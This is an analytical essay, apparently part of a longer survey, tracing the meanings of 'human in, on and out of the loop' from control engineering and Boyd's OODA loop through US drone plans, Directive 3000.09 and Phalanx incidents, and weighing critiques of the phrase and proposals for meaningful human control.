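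Engineers who designed military command systems were drawing similar cycles by about 1980. Joel Lawson, who worked for the US Navy, drew one with five steps: sense, process, compare, decide and act. In the third step, the commander compares the state of the world with a desired state, which makes Lawson's cycle much closer to a thermostat than Boyd's is. It suits a task with a clear aim, such as keeping enemy aircraft away from a fleet, but gives the commander little opportunity to discover that the aim was a mistake.

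Joseph Wohl, an engineer who studied Air Force command, published a four-step version in 1981: stimulus, hypothesis, option and response. His hypotheses were possible explanations of the incoming data. A group of radar echoes, for example, might be a raid or a decoy. His options were the actions a commander could take. Boyd later called the decision a "hypothesis", meaning a guess about what would work. Wohl's version more clearly separates uncertainty about what is happening from uncertainty about what to do. A commander may know what the enemy is doing and still not know how to respond.

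Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied military command, made the most systematic attempt to bring Boyd's cycle back to control theory. One of his criticisms was that the full diagram has so many feedback paths that it is really a model of stages with several loops running between them, rather than a loop itself.

Brehmer's more practical objection was that people who talk about a faster OODA loop usually mean faster decisions, which are only one source of delay. Orders also take time to reach the people who must carry them out, actions take time to have an effect, and news of the effect takes time to get back. For example, if an anti-aircraft crew's shells take 20 seconds to reach the target, cutting the crew's decision time from 5 seconds to 4 reduces the wait for a result only from 25 seconds to 24.

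In 2005 Brehmer proposed a revised model, the dynamic OODA loop. The commander starts with a mission. Staff collect information, make sense of it and plan, and their orders lead to military activity. The activity has effects, though friction may weaken or distort them, and sensors report the effects back to the staff. Boyd's diagram already had a return path through the environment, but Brehmer's version makes it much easier to see where time is lost. If reports take six hours to arrive, a commander gains little by choosing between plans in ten minutes instead of twenty. The model describes how one side commands its forces, but includes less about how to confuse the other side, which was the part that interested Boyd most.

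Boyd's defenders can accept that the diagram is not a simple loop. Richards puts "loop" in quotation marks, and Osinga argues that most critics have attacked a plain circle of four steps that Boyd never drew. Others drew that circle, and it spread widely. In *Joint Vision 2010*, a 1990s policy document, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised "OODA-loop dominance", by which they meant observing, orienting, deciding and acting much more quickly than an opponent. Osinga argues that Boyd's real subject was the ability to adapt, and that speed was only one part of it.

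This defends the 1995 diagram well, but it is a weaker defence of what Boyd taught earlier. Slightly East of New, which is sympathetic to Boyd, says that as late as 1989 he was still describing a straight sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, also from Slightly East of New, adds that in the late 1980s Richards treated a standard cycle from factory quality control as an example of the OODA loop in business, because the two looked alike then. Critics who thought Boyd was describing a simple circle had therefore understood his early account of the steps fairly well. They were less fair if they thought he cared only about speed, since he had been calling for irregularity and deception in his slides for years.

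## The US Air Force's 2009 drone plan and the move to "on the loop"

Many American officers took the OODA loop mainly as advice to decide faster than the enemy. The US Air Force applied this advice to drones in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047* (2009), which used the phrase "on the loop" for the people who would supervise the drones. Air Force leaders approved the plan in June 2009, according to the service's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), and the service's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced it in February 2014.

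The phrase "on the loop" may well be older than the plan. The planners put it in quotation marks and explained it in only a few words, as if they expected some readers to know it already.

A pilot shortage gave the Air Force a practical reason to want people to supervise drones rather than fly them. It expected its drone force to need nearly 15,000 people, including about 1,650 pilots, and was already about 100 pilots short. Predator pilots could fly by hand, monitor a partly automatic flight or have the aircraft follow a programmed route. If drones needed less attention, one pilot could supervise several.

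### Which loop the planners meant

Four passages mention a loop, and they do not all mean the same one:

| Page | Wording | Subject | Which loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | "man on the loop" | Communications that let people supervise drones | Supervisory control |
| 16 | "OODA" | Drones that shorten decision time | Boyd's cycle |
| 41 | "in the loop" and "on the loop" | Machines that make combat decisions | Boyd's cycle, with a human supervisor |
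| 42 | "man in the loop" | Crews that each handle several aircraft | Control of the aircraft |

On page 14 of its 2009 drone plan, the U.S. Air Force assumed that robust command and control would make possible "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of drones. The supervisor's outer loop, in Sheridan's sense, runs through a radio link, so it makes sense that the planners tied it to good communications. They also admitted that no link is completely reliable. If an enemy jams the link to an armed drone, the supervisor can no longer stop it and is now out of the loop. A designer could avoid this by making the drone hold its fire whenever it loses contact.

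Page 16 is about Boyd's cycle. The planners expected drones to "rapidly compress" the OODA loop by perceiving a situation and acting on it with little human input. They also imagined swarms, in which one pilot would direct many aircraft.

The best-known passage is on page 41, where the planners predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The sentence comes in a paragraph about the OODA loop, so the loop is most naturally read as Boyd's. But Boyd's diagram does not include a supervisor who watches someone else go through the cycle. That role comes from Sheridan's supervisory control, as on page 14, and the planners combined it with Boyd's loop.

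On page 42, the planners use "man in the loop" to describe a way to save staff. Software would fly routine parts of a mission so that a crew could handle several aircraft, and the Air Force expected this to cut the number of operators needed in transit by up to 40 per cent. This human has no attack to approve, because the drone is only flying to its patrol area. The planners therefore don't contradict themselves when they describe humans as leaving the loop on one page and keep a man in it on the next.

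### A cycle measured in nanoseconds

The planners also predicted that, by 2047, technology would cut the time needed to complete the OODA loop to "micro or nano-seconds". A computer may well choose between options that quickly, but no drone could complete Boyd's whole cycle in that time, because the cycle includes acting and observing the result. A radar pulse takes 100 microseconds to reach an aircraft 15 kilometres away and return, and a missile flying at one kilometre per second takes 15 seconds to get there. As Brehmer had objected, faster decisions remove only one of the delays. Saving even a second or two could still matter a great deal, for example to a ship with a missile closing in on it.

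The planners wrote that such speeds would turn the loop into a "perceive and act" vector, or line. They probably meant that orientation and decision would become too quick to notice. But a line has no return path, so taken literally, a drone that only perceived and acted would never learn whether it had hit the right target. Boyd allowed experienced people to skip the explicit decision, but he considered orientation the most important step.

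The speed also makes the supervisor's job harder. The U.S. Air Force wanted people to be able to override a drone or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously". If a drone makes a decision every microsecond and the supervisor takes half a second to react, the drone makes 500,000 decisions before the supervisor can respond to the first. The supervisor could stop the drone from acting further, but could not review each decision.

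The planners seem to have expected people to exercise much of their control in advance. Commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. The Air Force left it to political and military leaders to decide whether machines could make the decision to kill, and they would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions. Page 41 is therefore a forecast of what technology would make possible, and doesn't commit the Air Force to taking humans out of the decision to attack.

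### Marra and McNeil's claim

William Marra and Sonia McNeil, two recent Harvard law graduates, thought imprecise language was harming the debate about drones. In *Understanding "The Loop"* (2013), they wrote that when commentators argue over whether humans are in, on or out of the loop, "it is the OODA Loop they are talking about". They cited two works with "out of the loop" in their titles and the on-the-loop sentence from page 41 of the Flight Plan.

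Page 41 of the Air Force plan supports their claim better than their footnote suggests, because the sentence they quoted comes right after the planners' remarks on the OODA loop. But the footnote leaves out page 14, where "man on the loop" means supervisory control.

To explain the OODA loop, Marra and McNeil imagined a man called Dave who finds a boulder blocking the road, and then a robot called Hal that meets the same boulder. They also pointed to the four-stage model of automation that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000:

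| Boyd's step | Stage in the 2000 model | What Dave does | What could go wrong for Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | Looks at the boulder and the ground on either side | Its sensors can't see the ground beside the boulder |
| Orient | Information analysis | Realises that the boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, but that there is space on the left | It thinks too slowly and crashes |
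| Decide | Decision selection | Chooses the path on the left | It only knows how to stop and call its operator |
| Act | Action implementation | Walks round | It can't cross the rough ground |

Marra and McNeil said that the 2000 model "tracks OODA". Its stages match Boyd's well, but this doesn't show that the engineers were talking about his loop, because almost any account of doing something on purpose includes finding out what is going on, making sense of it, choosing and acting.

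The two models also differ in purpose, since the engineers wanted to know how much of each stage a designer should automate and Boyd wanted to know how to disrupt an opponent. Marra and McNeil blurred this difference when they wrote that even the OODA loop's "proponents" admit that it is a gross oversimplification. They cited the 2000 paper, in which the engineers were describing their own model.

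The boulder example also has no opponent, since the boulder doesn't move in response to Dave or try to confuse him. In one version, Hal turns left, advances five feet and checks whether the road ahead is clear, then goes another five feet if it isn't. This is ordinary feedback, which an engineer could have designed without having heard of Boyd.

### Does the claim hold?

The claim doesn't fit the history. Engineers put X-15 test pilots in the control loop of the Johnsville centrifuge in 1957, and McRuer and Krendel wrote of "pilot-in-the-loop" analysis in 1974. Boyd didn't write about getting inside an enemy's time scale until 1976. Long afterwards, the makers of guided bombs were still using "man-in-the-loop" for a steering link, without referring to Boyd.

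Marra and McNeil could reply that they were describing what people meant by the phrase around 2012, not where it came from. The Flight Plan shows that some people in the Air Force had connected "on the loop" with Boyd, and anyone who learned the phrase from page 41 could reasonably have thought of the OODA loop.

But the weapon categories don't fit Boyd's cycle very well. An operator who watches a weapon pick its targets and can stop it observes, orients and decides whether to step in, which are three of Boyd's four steps. If "the loop" meant the OODA loop, this operator would be mostly in it. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions put the operator on the loop, however many of those steps the operator goes through.

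The claim is therefore too broad. It is right about some of the American military discussion of drones, but wrong about much of the engineering and the most widely used definitions.

Boyd's four steps may still be useful for asking what a human does. A drone could collect and sort video by itself and then wait for a person to choose a target, which would leave the person out of the first two steps but in the third. In an earlier version of their paper for the Brookings Institution, Marra and McNeil (2012) conceded that it is "too simplistic" to say only that humans are in or out of the loop. A machine may go through the loop hundreds or thousands of times in one mission, for different purposes. They suggested that a law could let a drone complete loops by itself when it is only crossing empty airspace, but require a person's permission before it uses force.

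They also argued that a machine's autonomy depends not only on how often it needs a person, but also on how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings and how much discretion it has. Suppose Hal normally considers only actions with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, and its best remaining option is to jump over the boulder, with an 80 per cent chance. A cautious Hal stops and calls for help, while a more assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps. Knowing only that Hal has a human supervisor is not enough to predict which it will do.

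Both versions of the paper name the wrong aircraft in the story of Boyd and the Korean War. Boyd compared the American F-86 with the Soviet MiG-15. The 2012 version names the F-80, which did fly in that war. The 2013 version names the F-18, which first flew in 1978, against a "MiG-5". The errors don't affect what the paper says about drones, but they suggest that its authors knew the Korean story as a familiar anecdote and had not looked closely at the air war.

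### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), instead requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

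The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can monitor and halt its attacks. Other autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further intervention once somebody has activated them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, labels these three groups "in", "on" and "out of the loop".

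The labels are convenient, but they conflict with how weapon makers have used the phrase. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous, and so in the loop, because a person selected its target, even though nobody can steer it after launch. A bomb that a crew member steers by hand all the way down has what the Air Force called a "man-in-the-loop link", but it probably falls outside the policy because the directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides manually.

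The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explained that the right amount of judgement can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. People can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, long before it finds anything to attack, and they need not control it manually. Unlike the 1987 statute on missile defence, the directive does not require an affirmative human decision before a weapon fires.

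A rule about judgement and a rule about the loop can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. An operator who approves every strike by reflex is in the loop but exercises hardly any judgement. Another case is a commander who spends a day studying a stretch of sea, makes sure that no civilian ships are due, and releases an autonomous weapon there for one hour. The commander may be out of the loop once the weapon starts searching for targets, but has probably exercised much more judgement than the operator.

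This only works if the weapon does what the commander expected. The directive therefore requires weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request further input from an operator. Both the 2012 version and the revised one also require feedback to the operator and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which a person in Sheridan's outer loop needs. The 2012 version called for "traceable feedback on system status", and the revised text, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, calls for "transparent feedback".

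Senior officials also have to review many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. They approve a type of weapon, not an individual attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this loophole and judged that the revision had not radically changed the 2012 policy. It also quoted a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review.

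### "Always in the loop"

American officials nevertheless often say that policy requires a human in the loop. A 2024 article in Providence, a magazine about religion and foreign policy, complained that Defense Department officials had said this at more conferences than its author could count. The article said this "is not now, nor has it ever been" the department's policy. Michael Horowitz, whom the department had asked to update the directive in 2022, also wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials often cite a requirement that doesn't exist.

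The exception is nuclear weapons. Providence found only one mention of a human in the loop in the department's strategy and policy, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The review includes a promise to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The president makes the decision, but people must also be involved in supplying the information and carrying out the order.

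For other weapons, it is often unclear which loop an official means. The Providence article gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to the right area, switches on its own radar and calculates how to intercept the target. An official could honestly describe the pilot as out of the loop, because the missile steers itself, or in the loop, because the pilot decides to launch it.

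The article also objects that thinking in terms of "in the loop" means starting with the machine's task and then finding a place for the human, when it would be better to decide first what people should do and then how machines can help. This objection is easy to overstate, since a bad phrase doesn't force anyone to design a bad weapon, but it fits page 41 of the Flight Plan rather well. The planners first predicted how fast the machine would be, then gave the human whatever job was still possible at that speed.

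In 2026, a Defense Department official repeated the claim about policy, telling NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department makes sure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to the official, Directive 3000.09 holds that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

The official's statement is wrong by the Congressional Research Service's labels, because the directive allows weapons with a human out of the loop. It makes sense only if the loop includes the person who switches the weapon on, and by that definition almost every weapon has a human in the loop. The official then said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. "In the loop" may have meant something closer to this kind of responsibility, which a commander can have without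 having approved an attack or been able to stop it.

President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the existing definitions needed only an update and that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

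Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished a draft defence bill in June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the committee tried to make it more specific. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something failed. Operators would also receive data for monitoring the weapon, and the system would record how it selected targets.

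Most of this describes a human on the loop. The committee would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, the requirements it lists cover what the weapon must provide for its supervisor, but do not include a person's approval before each attack. NOTUS noted that the bill does not specify what the supervisor's judgement would have to involve.

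## How the loops compare, and what weapon classification took from them

An engineer could place the operator described in the Senate committee's draft bill in any of three loops, depending on whether the operator was monitoring the weapon, ending an attack or steering by hand. The table below lists these and the other loops people may mean when they talk about a human in, on or out of the loop.

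| Loop | What circulates | What the person does | Typical time scale | Without the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tracking (gun directors, tracking experiments) | The gap between target and aim, and corrections to it | Turns a handwheel or moves a stick to close the gap | Each correction follows the error by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | The aim drifts off, unless a motor or radar takes over |
| Man-in-the-loop simulation | Control movements, and the computed readings and forces | Flies or operates the simulated machine | Same as the real machine | The program can run, but nobody learns how a person would behave |
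| Supervisory control | Reports from the machine, and new instructions | Sets goals, monitors and intervenes | Seconds to hours | The machine carries on with its last instructions |
| Guidance link | Pictures from the weapon, and steering commands | Steers the weapon towards a chosen point | Up to a minute or so, until impact | The weapon keeps its last aim point or misses |
| Boyd's cycle | Observations, including the results of earlier actions | Observes, orients, decides and acts against an opponent | Seconds for a pilot, hours or days for an army | That side stops adapting, unless a machine takes over |
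| Authorisation ("in the loop") | A proposed attack, and a yes or no | Approves or refuses | Seconds to days | The weapon holds its fire |
| Veto ("on the loop") | News of what the weapon is doing, and perhaps an order to stop | Watches, and may stop it | Seconds | The weapon keeps attacking |
| Being informed | News | Listens | Minutes to weeks | The action goes ahead as before |

These loops all include a person who receives information about some action, but they have little else in common. In the first five, the person's response changes what happens next, and the person then learns the result. Authorisation and veto require the person to respond but not to learn the result, and being informed requires neither.

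The loops differ most in the last column. A wartime gun was useless without its trackers. A weapon that needs approval is harmless without the approver, but one that fires unless a supervisor vetoes it is most dangerous when the supervisor is missing.

The weapon categories resemble control engineering in that something has to pass through a person, though it is permission rather than an error signal. "On the loop" adds a supervisor like Sheridan's, and the Air Force's 2009 drone plan connected that supervisor to Boyd's cycle. The phrase is older than these uses, since DiNapoli cites a 1965 review for NASA in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into closed loops without "a human in the loop" and systems containing one. The resemblance is clear, but it is much less clear how the phrase passed from engineers to the people who classify weapons, or whether those people knew its origin.

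### Several loops under one name

The US Air Force is developing an uncrewed jet to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, compared the fighter pilot's role to calling plays in American football. Suppose the pilot sends the jet to attack a radar station, and on the way it turns aside to shoot at something that threatens the pilot. The pilot was in the loop for the decision to attack the radar station, but may have been out of it for the decision to turn aside and shoot.

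DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses this aircraft to argue that whether a human counts as in the loop depends on where the speaker draws it. He cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, who counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The former judge James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, since a human wrote the code and chose to use the machine. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes the same argument as DiNapoli about an air-to-air missile.

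People can say which loop they mean. "The pilot approves every target but does not steer" is only a few words longer than "human in the loop" and clears up most of the confusion about Kendall's jet.

This is harder when several programs pass choices to one another. At a US military demonstration in 2020, a system called TITAN combined data from many sensors. Prometheus picked out threats in that data and produced their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target to a weapon. An officer who approved the final match would be in an easily identified loop, but the software would already have done most of the selecting. DiNapoli adds that none of the three systems is a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover them.

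### Approval drawn as a circuit

A circle suggests that something comes back. Wilson and colleagues object that in decision systems it usually doesn't.

Armed forces can reply that they have a return path. The US targeting cycle has six steps, starting with the commander's objectives and ending with an assessment of the attack. If a commander approves a strike on Monday and learns on Tuesday that it hit the wrong building, the commander can demand better evidence on Wednesday. This process is a closed loop, even if it involves several offices and takes two days.

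This reply works well for the organisation but hardly works for the individual approval. A driver who steers slightly wrong sees the car drift and steers back before anything happens. The commander's correction comes after the strike, so it helps only the people near Wednesday's target. Wilson and colleagues make a similar distinction about software that learns from people's corrections. They accept that the learning is a real loop, but point out that nobody designed it to provide oversight.

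### Steering mistaken for authorising

An operator who corrects a bomb's course twice a second for 40 seconds makes 80 corrections, but may never reconsider whether to attack. The Grdelica bombing showed how little a guidance loop may help with that decision. Because "man in the loop" can describe both steering a weapon and approving an attack, a buyer who is promised accuracy may think they have been promised restraint.

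People also read the newer meaning back into the older one. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) describes "in the loop" as originally an engineering term for a human who could halt a system. The early engineering cases hardly support this. Gun trackers and X-15 pilots were in the loop because they kept a system working. A person who mainly watches a system and can halt it is closer to Sheridan's supervisor.

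The confusion may have affected diplomacy too. DiNapoli reports that the United States has repeatedly rejected proposals for "meaningful human control" of weapons, and that a 2018 American working paper kept describing control as "manual control". A government that takes "control" to mean steering is likely to refuse to require it, even if the other side only wanted somebody to make an informed decision.

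The overlap is partly justified, because steering brings some authority with it. Someone who can steer a bomb onto a bridge can usually steer it into the river instead, so a guidance link provides a kind of veto even if nobody intended one. A missile that guides itself after launch may not allow this. The veto lasts only as long as the link, and it helps only if the operator notices a reason to use it.

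### The person as a delay

In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led US Northern Command, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In some systems, he said, the human "is the loop". He wanted machines to do what they could at the "speed of relevance" and leave the key ethical decisions to people. By 2024 Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a human could still be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

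This way of talking owes much to Boyd's emphasis on tempo, because when the aim is to finish the cycle before the enemy does, the most noticeable thing about a person is how long they take.

Michael Raska, of the Singapore research school RSIS, argued for faster cycles in January 2025. He reported that Ukrainian forces use AI to process drone footage in seconds, when people might take hours. He expects that within two decades "Super OODA Loops" will run mostly without people and be able, for example, to intercept hypersonic missiles under rules that commanders set in advance. He also worries that such systems could mistake civilians for threats, that enemies could feed them false data, and that nobody would know whom to blame.

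The Ukrainian example supports automating the search more than it supports removing the approver. Suppose analysts take two hours to find a target in the footage and a commander takes five minutes to approve the strike. If software cuts the search to ten seconds and the commander still approves the strike, the total falls from 125 minutes to just over five, a saving of 96 per cent. Removing the commander would save only another five minutes, although five minutes is far too long when a missile is 12 seconds away.

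Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argued that AI makes people more important in command. He emphasized orientation, as Boyd did in his later briefings. A program that pursues a fixed goal quickly may keep pursuing it after the situation has changed and the goal no longer makes sense. Johnson also doubted that armies could confine the effects of AI to small tactical decisions. For example, if an automatic system shoots down a reconnaissance aircraft within seconds, two governments may then have to work to avoid a war.

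Part of Johnson's argument is out of date. He described AI as software that finds patterns in fixed datasets and can't cope with novelty, and AI systems have since become far more general. But nobody has records of a nuclear war to train them on, and tactical decisions can still have strategic effects however capable the AI is.

His point about trust may also have become more important. Johnson cites research which found that automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, is stronger when a task is demanding, stressful and short of time. Speeding up the machine can therefore weaken a human check without anybody abolishing it. For example, an officer may still have to press the button, but have 20 recommendations to review instead of two. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised a similar concern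 at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, questions whether speed is the right measure. A side may gain more by acting at the right moment than by acting first, and its opponent may not make decisions the way it imagines. Daniels also cites a 2020 RAND war game in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation, and the machines responded less well than people might have to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. One war game is weak evidence, but it illustrates a danger that measuring speed would miss.

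Raska and Johnson disagree less than they seem to. Raska is most convincing about intercepting missiles, where a person may be too slow, while Johnson is most convincing about questions such as when a state should sue for peace, where saving a minute hardly matters. Choosing targets on land falls awkwardly between these two cases.

A person may even be included in the loop because they are slow. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a human can play in an automated decision, and DiNapoli reproduces their list. One role is "friction", which means slowing the machine down.

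### Information that passes for control

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", which they compare to greenwashing, to mean mentioning a human so that a system looks safer than anyone has shown it to be. They argue that the law can reward this. Some protections in European data law apply only to fully automated decisions, so a lender whose software rejects applicants could avoid them by having an employee glance at each rejection.

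They also doubt that adding a person improves decisions. They cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while there were gains in creative tasks. Adding people made the results worse when the AI was better than the people, but the combination helped when the people were better.

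This finding casts doubt on the assumption that a human check must make a weapon more accurate, though it is weaker evidence about weapons in particular because the survey covered many kinds of task. People may also want a person involved so that somebody is accountable for a killing, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, they say, the claim is likely to be humanwashing. This seems a sensible default, but it could miss a rare and valuable veto. A supervisor who stops one attack in 10,000 would appear to have no effect in almost any study, even though that attack might have been on an airliner.

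Information and control are also harder to separate than the objection implies. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, received false alarms of an American nuclear attack. Carnegie Council says his job was to alert the Soviet leaders if the data supported a launch, and he had 30 minutes. He judged that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov influenced the people who controlled the missiles by deciding what to tell them.

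The same is true of anyone, or any program, that selects what appears on a commander's screen. Johnson quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that a machine gains power over people by choosing what to show them and what to leave out. Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggests that control also affects what people know, because those who lose control of a task also lose track of it. So it is fair to object to calling someone who only receives reports "in control", but less fair to treat the reports as unimportant.

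### A Phalanx gun in automatic mode

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles at close range. The US Navy first installed one in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. According to the Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun can by itself search for targets, determine whether they are threats, track them, fire, and assess whether it has destroyed them. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, another Navy publication, that the Navy created such guns for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times".

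The gun has two main modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer fires on its own, though an operator can override it.

The Phalanx's radar follows both the incoming missile and the gun's own shells, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The computer measures the gap between them and shifts the aim to close it. Wartime gun directors received no information about where their shells went, so the Phalanx closes, without a person, a loop that they left open.

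NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* says that in automatic control the gun ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would take about 18 seconds to travel between those points, so an alert operator might have that long to prevent the first shot. The missile would hit the ship 12 seconds after the gun opened fire. At 4,500 rounds per minute, the gun fires 75 rounds in the one second an operator might take to react, and its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 21 seconds.

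With the gun in automatic mode, the answer to whether a human is in the loop changes from row to row of the first table:

| Loop | Is a human in it? |
|---|---|
| Manual tracking | No. The radar and computer correct the aim |
| Man-in-the-loop simulation | No, unless the crew is practising against simulated missiles |
| Supervisory control | Yes, if somebody monitors the gun and can change its mode |
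| Guidance link | No. Nobody can steer a shell after it leaves the barrel |
| Boyd's cycle | In the captain's slower cycle, yes. In the gun's cycle for each missile, no |
| Authorisation | For each missile, no. For switching to automatic, yes |
| Veto | Yes, if somebody is watching and has time to act |
| Being informed | Yes, if somebody is watching, though perhaps only after the gun has fired |

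This is a human-on-the-loop weapon under the usual categories. The label is correct, but it leaves out most of what the table contains.

The attack on the frigate USS Stark shows what can go wrong in manual mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had no warning until a lookout saw a missile, which left only a few seconds to respond. The crew was still switching the ship's Phalanx gun from manual to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

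According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, an official said that the gun would not have fired in manual mode but should have sounded an alarm. Investigators suspected that the gun was not fully working. The Stark's crew was therefore in the loop in that the gun needed their authorisation to fire, but out of it in that they were not informed. The gun did not fire, which is how a human-in-the-loop weapon should behave when nobody approves an attack, but in this case that was the dangerous outcome. Nobody can be sure that automatic mode would have saved the ship.

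In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode a few miles from the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The Phalanx fired a burst at the chaff, and about four rounds struck the Missouri. One went through a bulkhead, but nobody was hurt.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the burst to a malfunction during an engagement with a real Iraqi missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in a false alarm later that day and says only that the gun locked onto the chaff. If that is all that happened, the gun may have been working much as its designers intended, in a situation where its crew should not have left it on automatic.

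The US Army uses C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx, to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said the human "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. Unlike the Jarrett's crew, this operator is in the loop of authorisation. But with so little time to judge, the operator may contribute hardly more to the decision than the crew did.

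### Whether to keep the phrase

"Human in the loop" is short, and most people understand it to mean that a person has some part in what the machine does. DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to drop the phrase but grants that it has this appeal and that it described simpler machines well enough for many years.

A law or treaty could also define the phrase, for example by stating that a human is in the loop only if a person who has seen current information about a particular target approves an attack on it before the weapon fires. That would settle which loop the drafters meant, and it would exclude both steering alone and approval by someone who knows nothing about the target. Lawyers often give ordinary words special definitions, and Human Rights Watch's three categories are already definitions of this kind.

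People repeat the phrase "human in the loop" more readily than its definition. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, as saying that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". It then describes current policy as keeping a "human in the loop" for lethal decisions. Hicks mentioned responsibility, not a loop, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop.

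Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed talking instead about computers in the loop, with people at the centre. Wilson and colleagues reply that people would still be looking for a loop that may not exist.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must know or do, so an operator asleep at the controls could count. DiNapoli adds that it draws attention to the machine's users and away from its designers. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

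The second objection applies much better to the weapon categories than to the engineers' loop, because the categories kept the person and left out most of the rest of the circuit. McRuer and Krendel could not describe a pilot's behaviour without describing the aircraft, and a servo engineer investigating the McCain would have started with the display and the controls.

DiNapoli would replace the loop with meaningful human control, which he defines as a human's ability to understand a system's outcomes and shape them. People can exercise this control when they design and test the system, operate it, or supervise it. If they have less control at one stage, they need more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his own well-taught child walk ahead to the road but keeps a hand near the neighbour's child.

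This test does lead to better questions about the Jarrett. The crew could shape the outcome because they could have left the gun in manual mode, so an investigator would have to ask whether they understood that an automatic gun might fire at chaff with a friendly battleship behind it. The gun can be classified as "on the loop" without asking that question.

But the test is very broad. Three of the four earlier definitions DiNapoli reviews require some ability to intervene, and he drops this requirement because he thinks it is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do. On his account, even a fully automatic C-RAM can be under meaningful human control if its engineers have done their work well. DiNapoli acknowledges that this is close to Baker's argument that a human is always in the loop.

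DiNapoli defends the vagueness of his standard by comparing it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because courts have given the reasonable person a fairly settled meaning by deciding many cases, and they rarely decide whether a weapon was under control.

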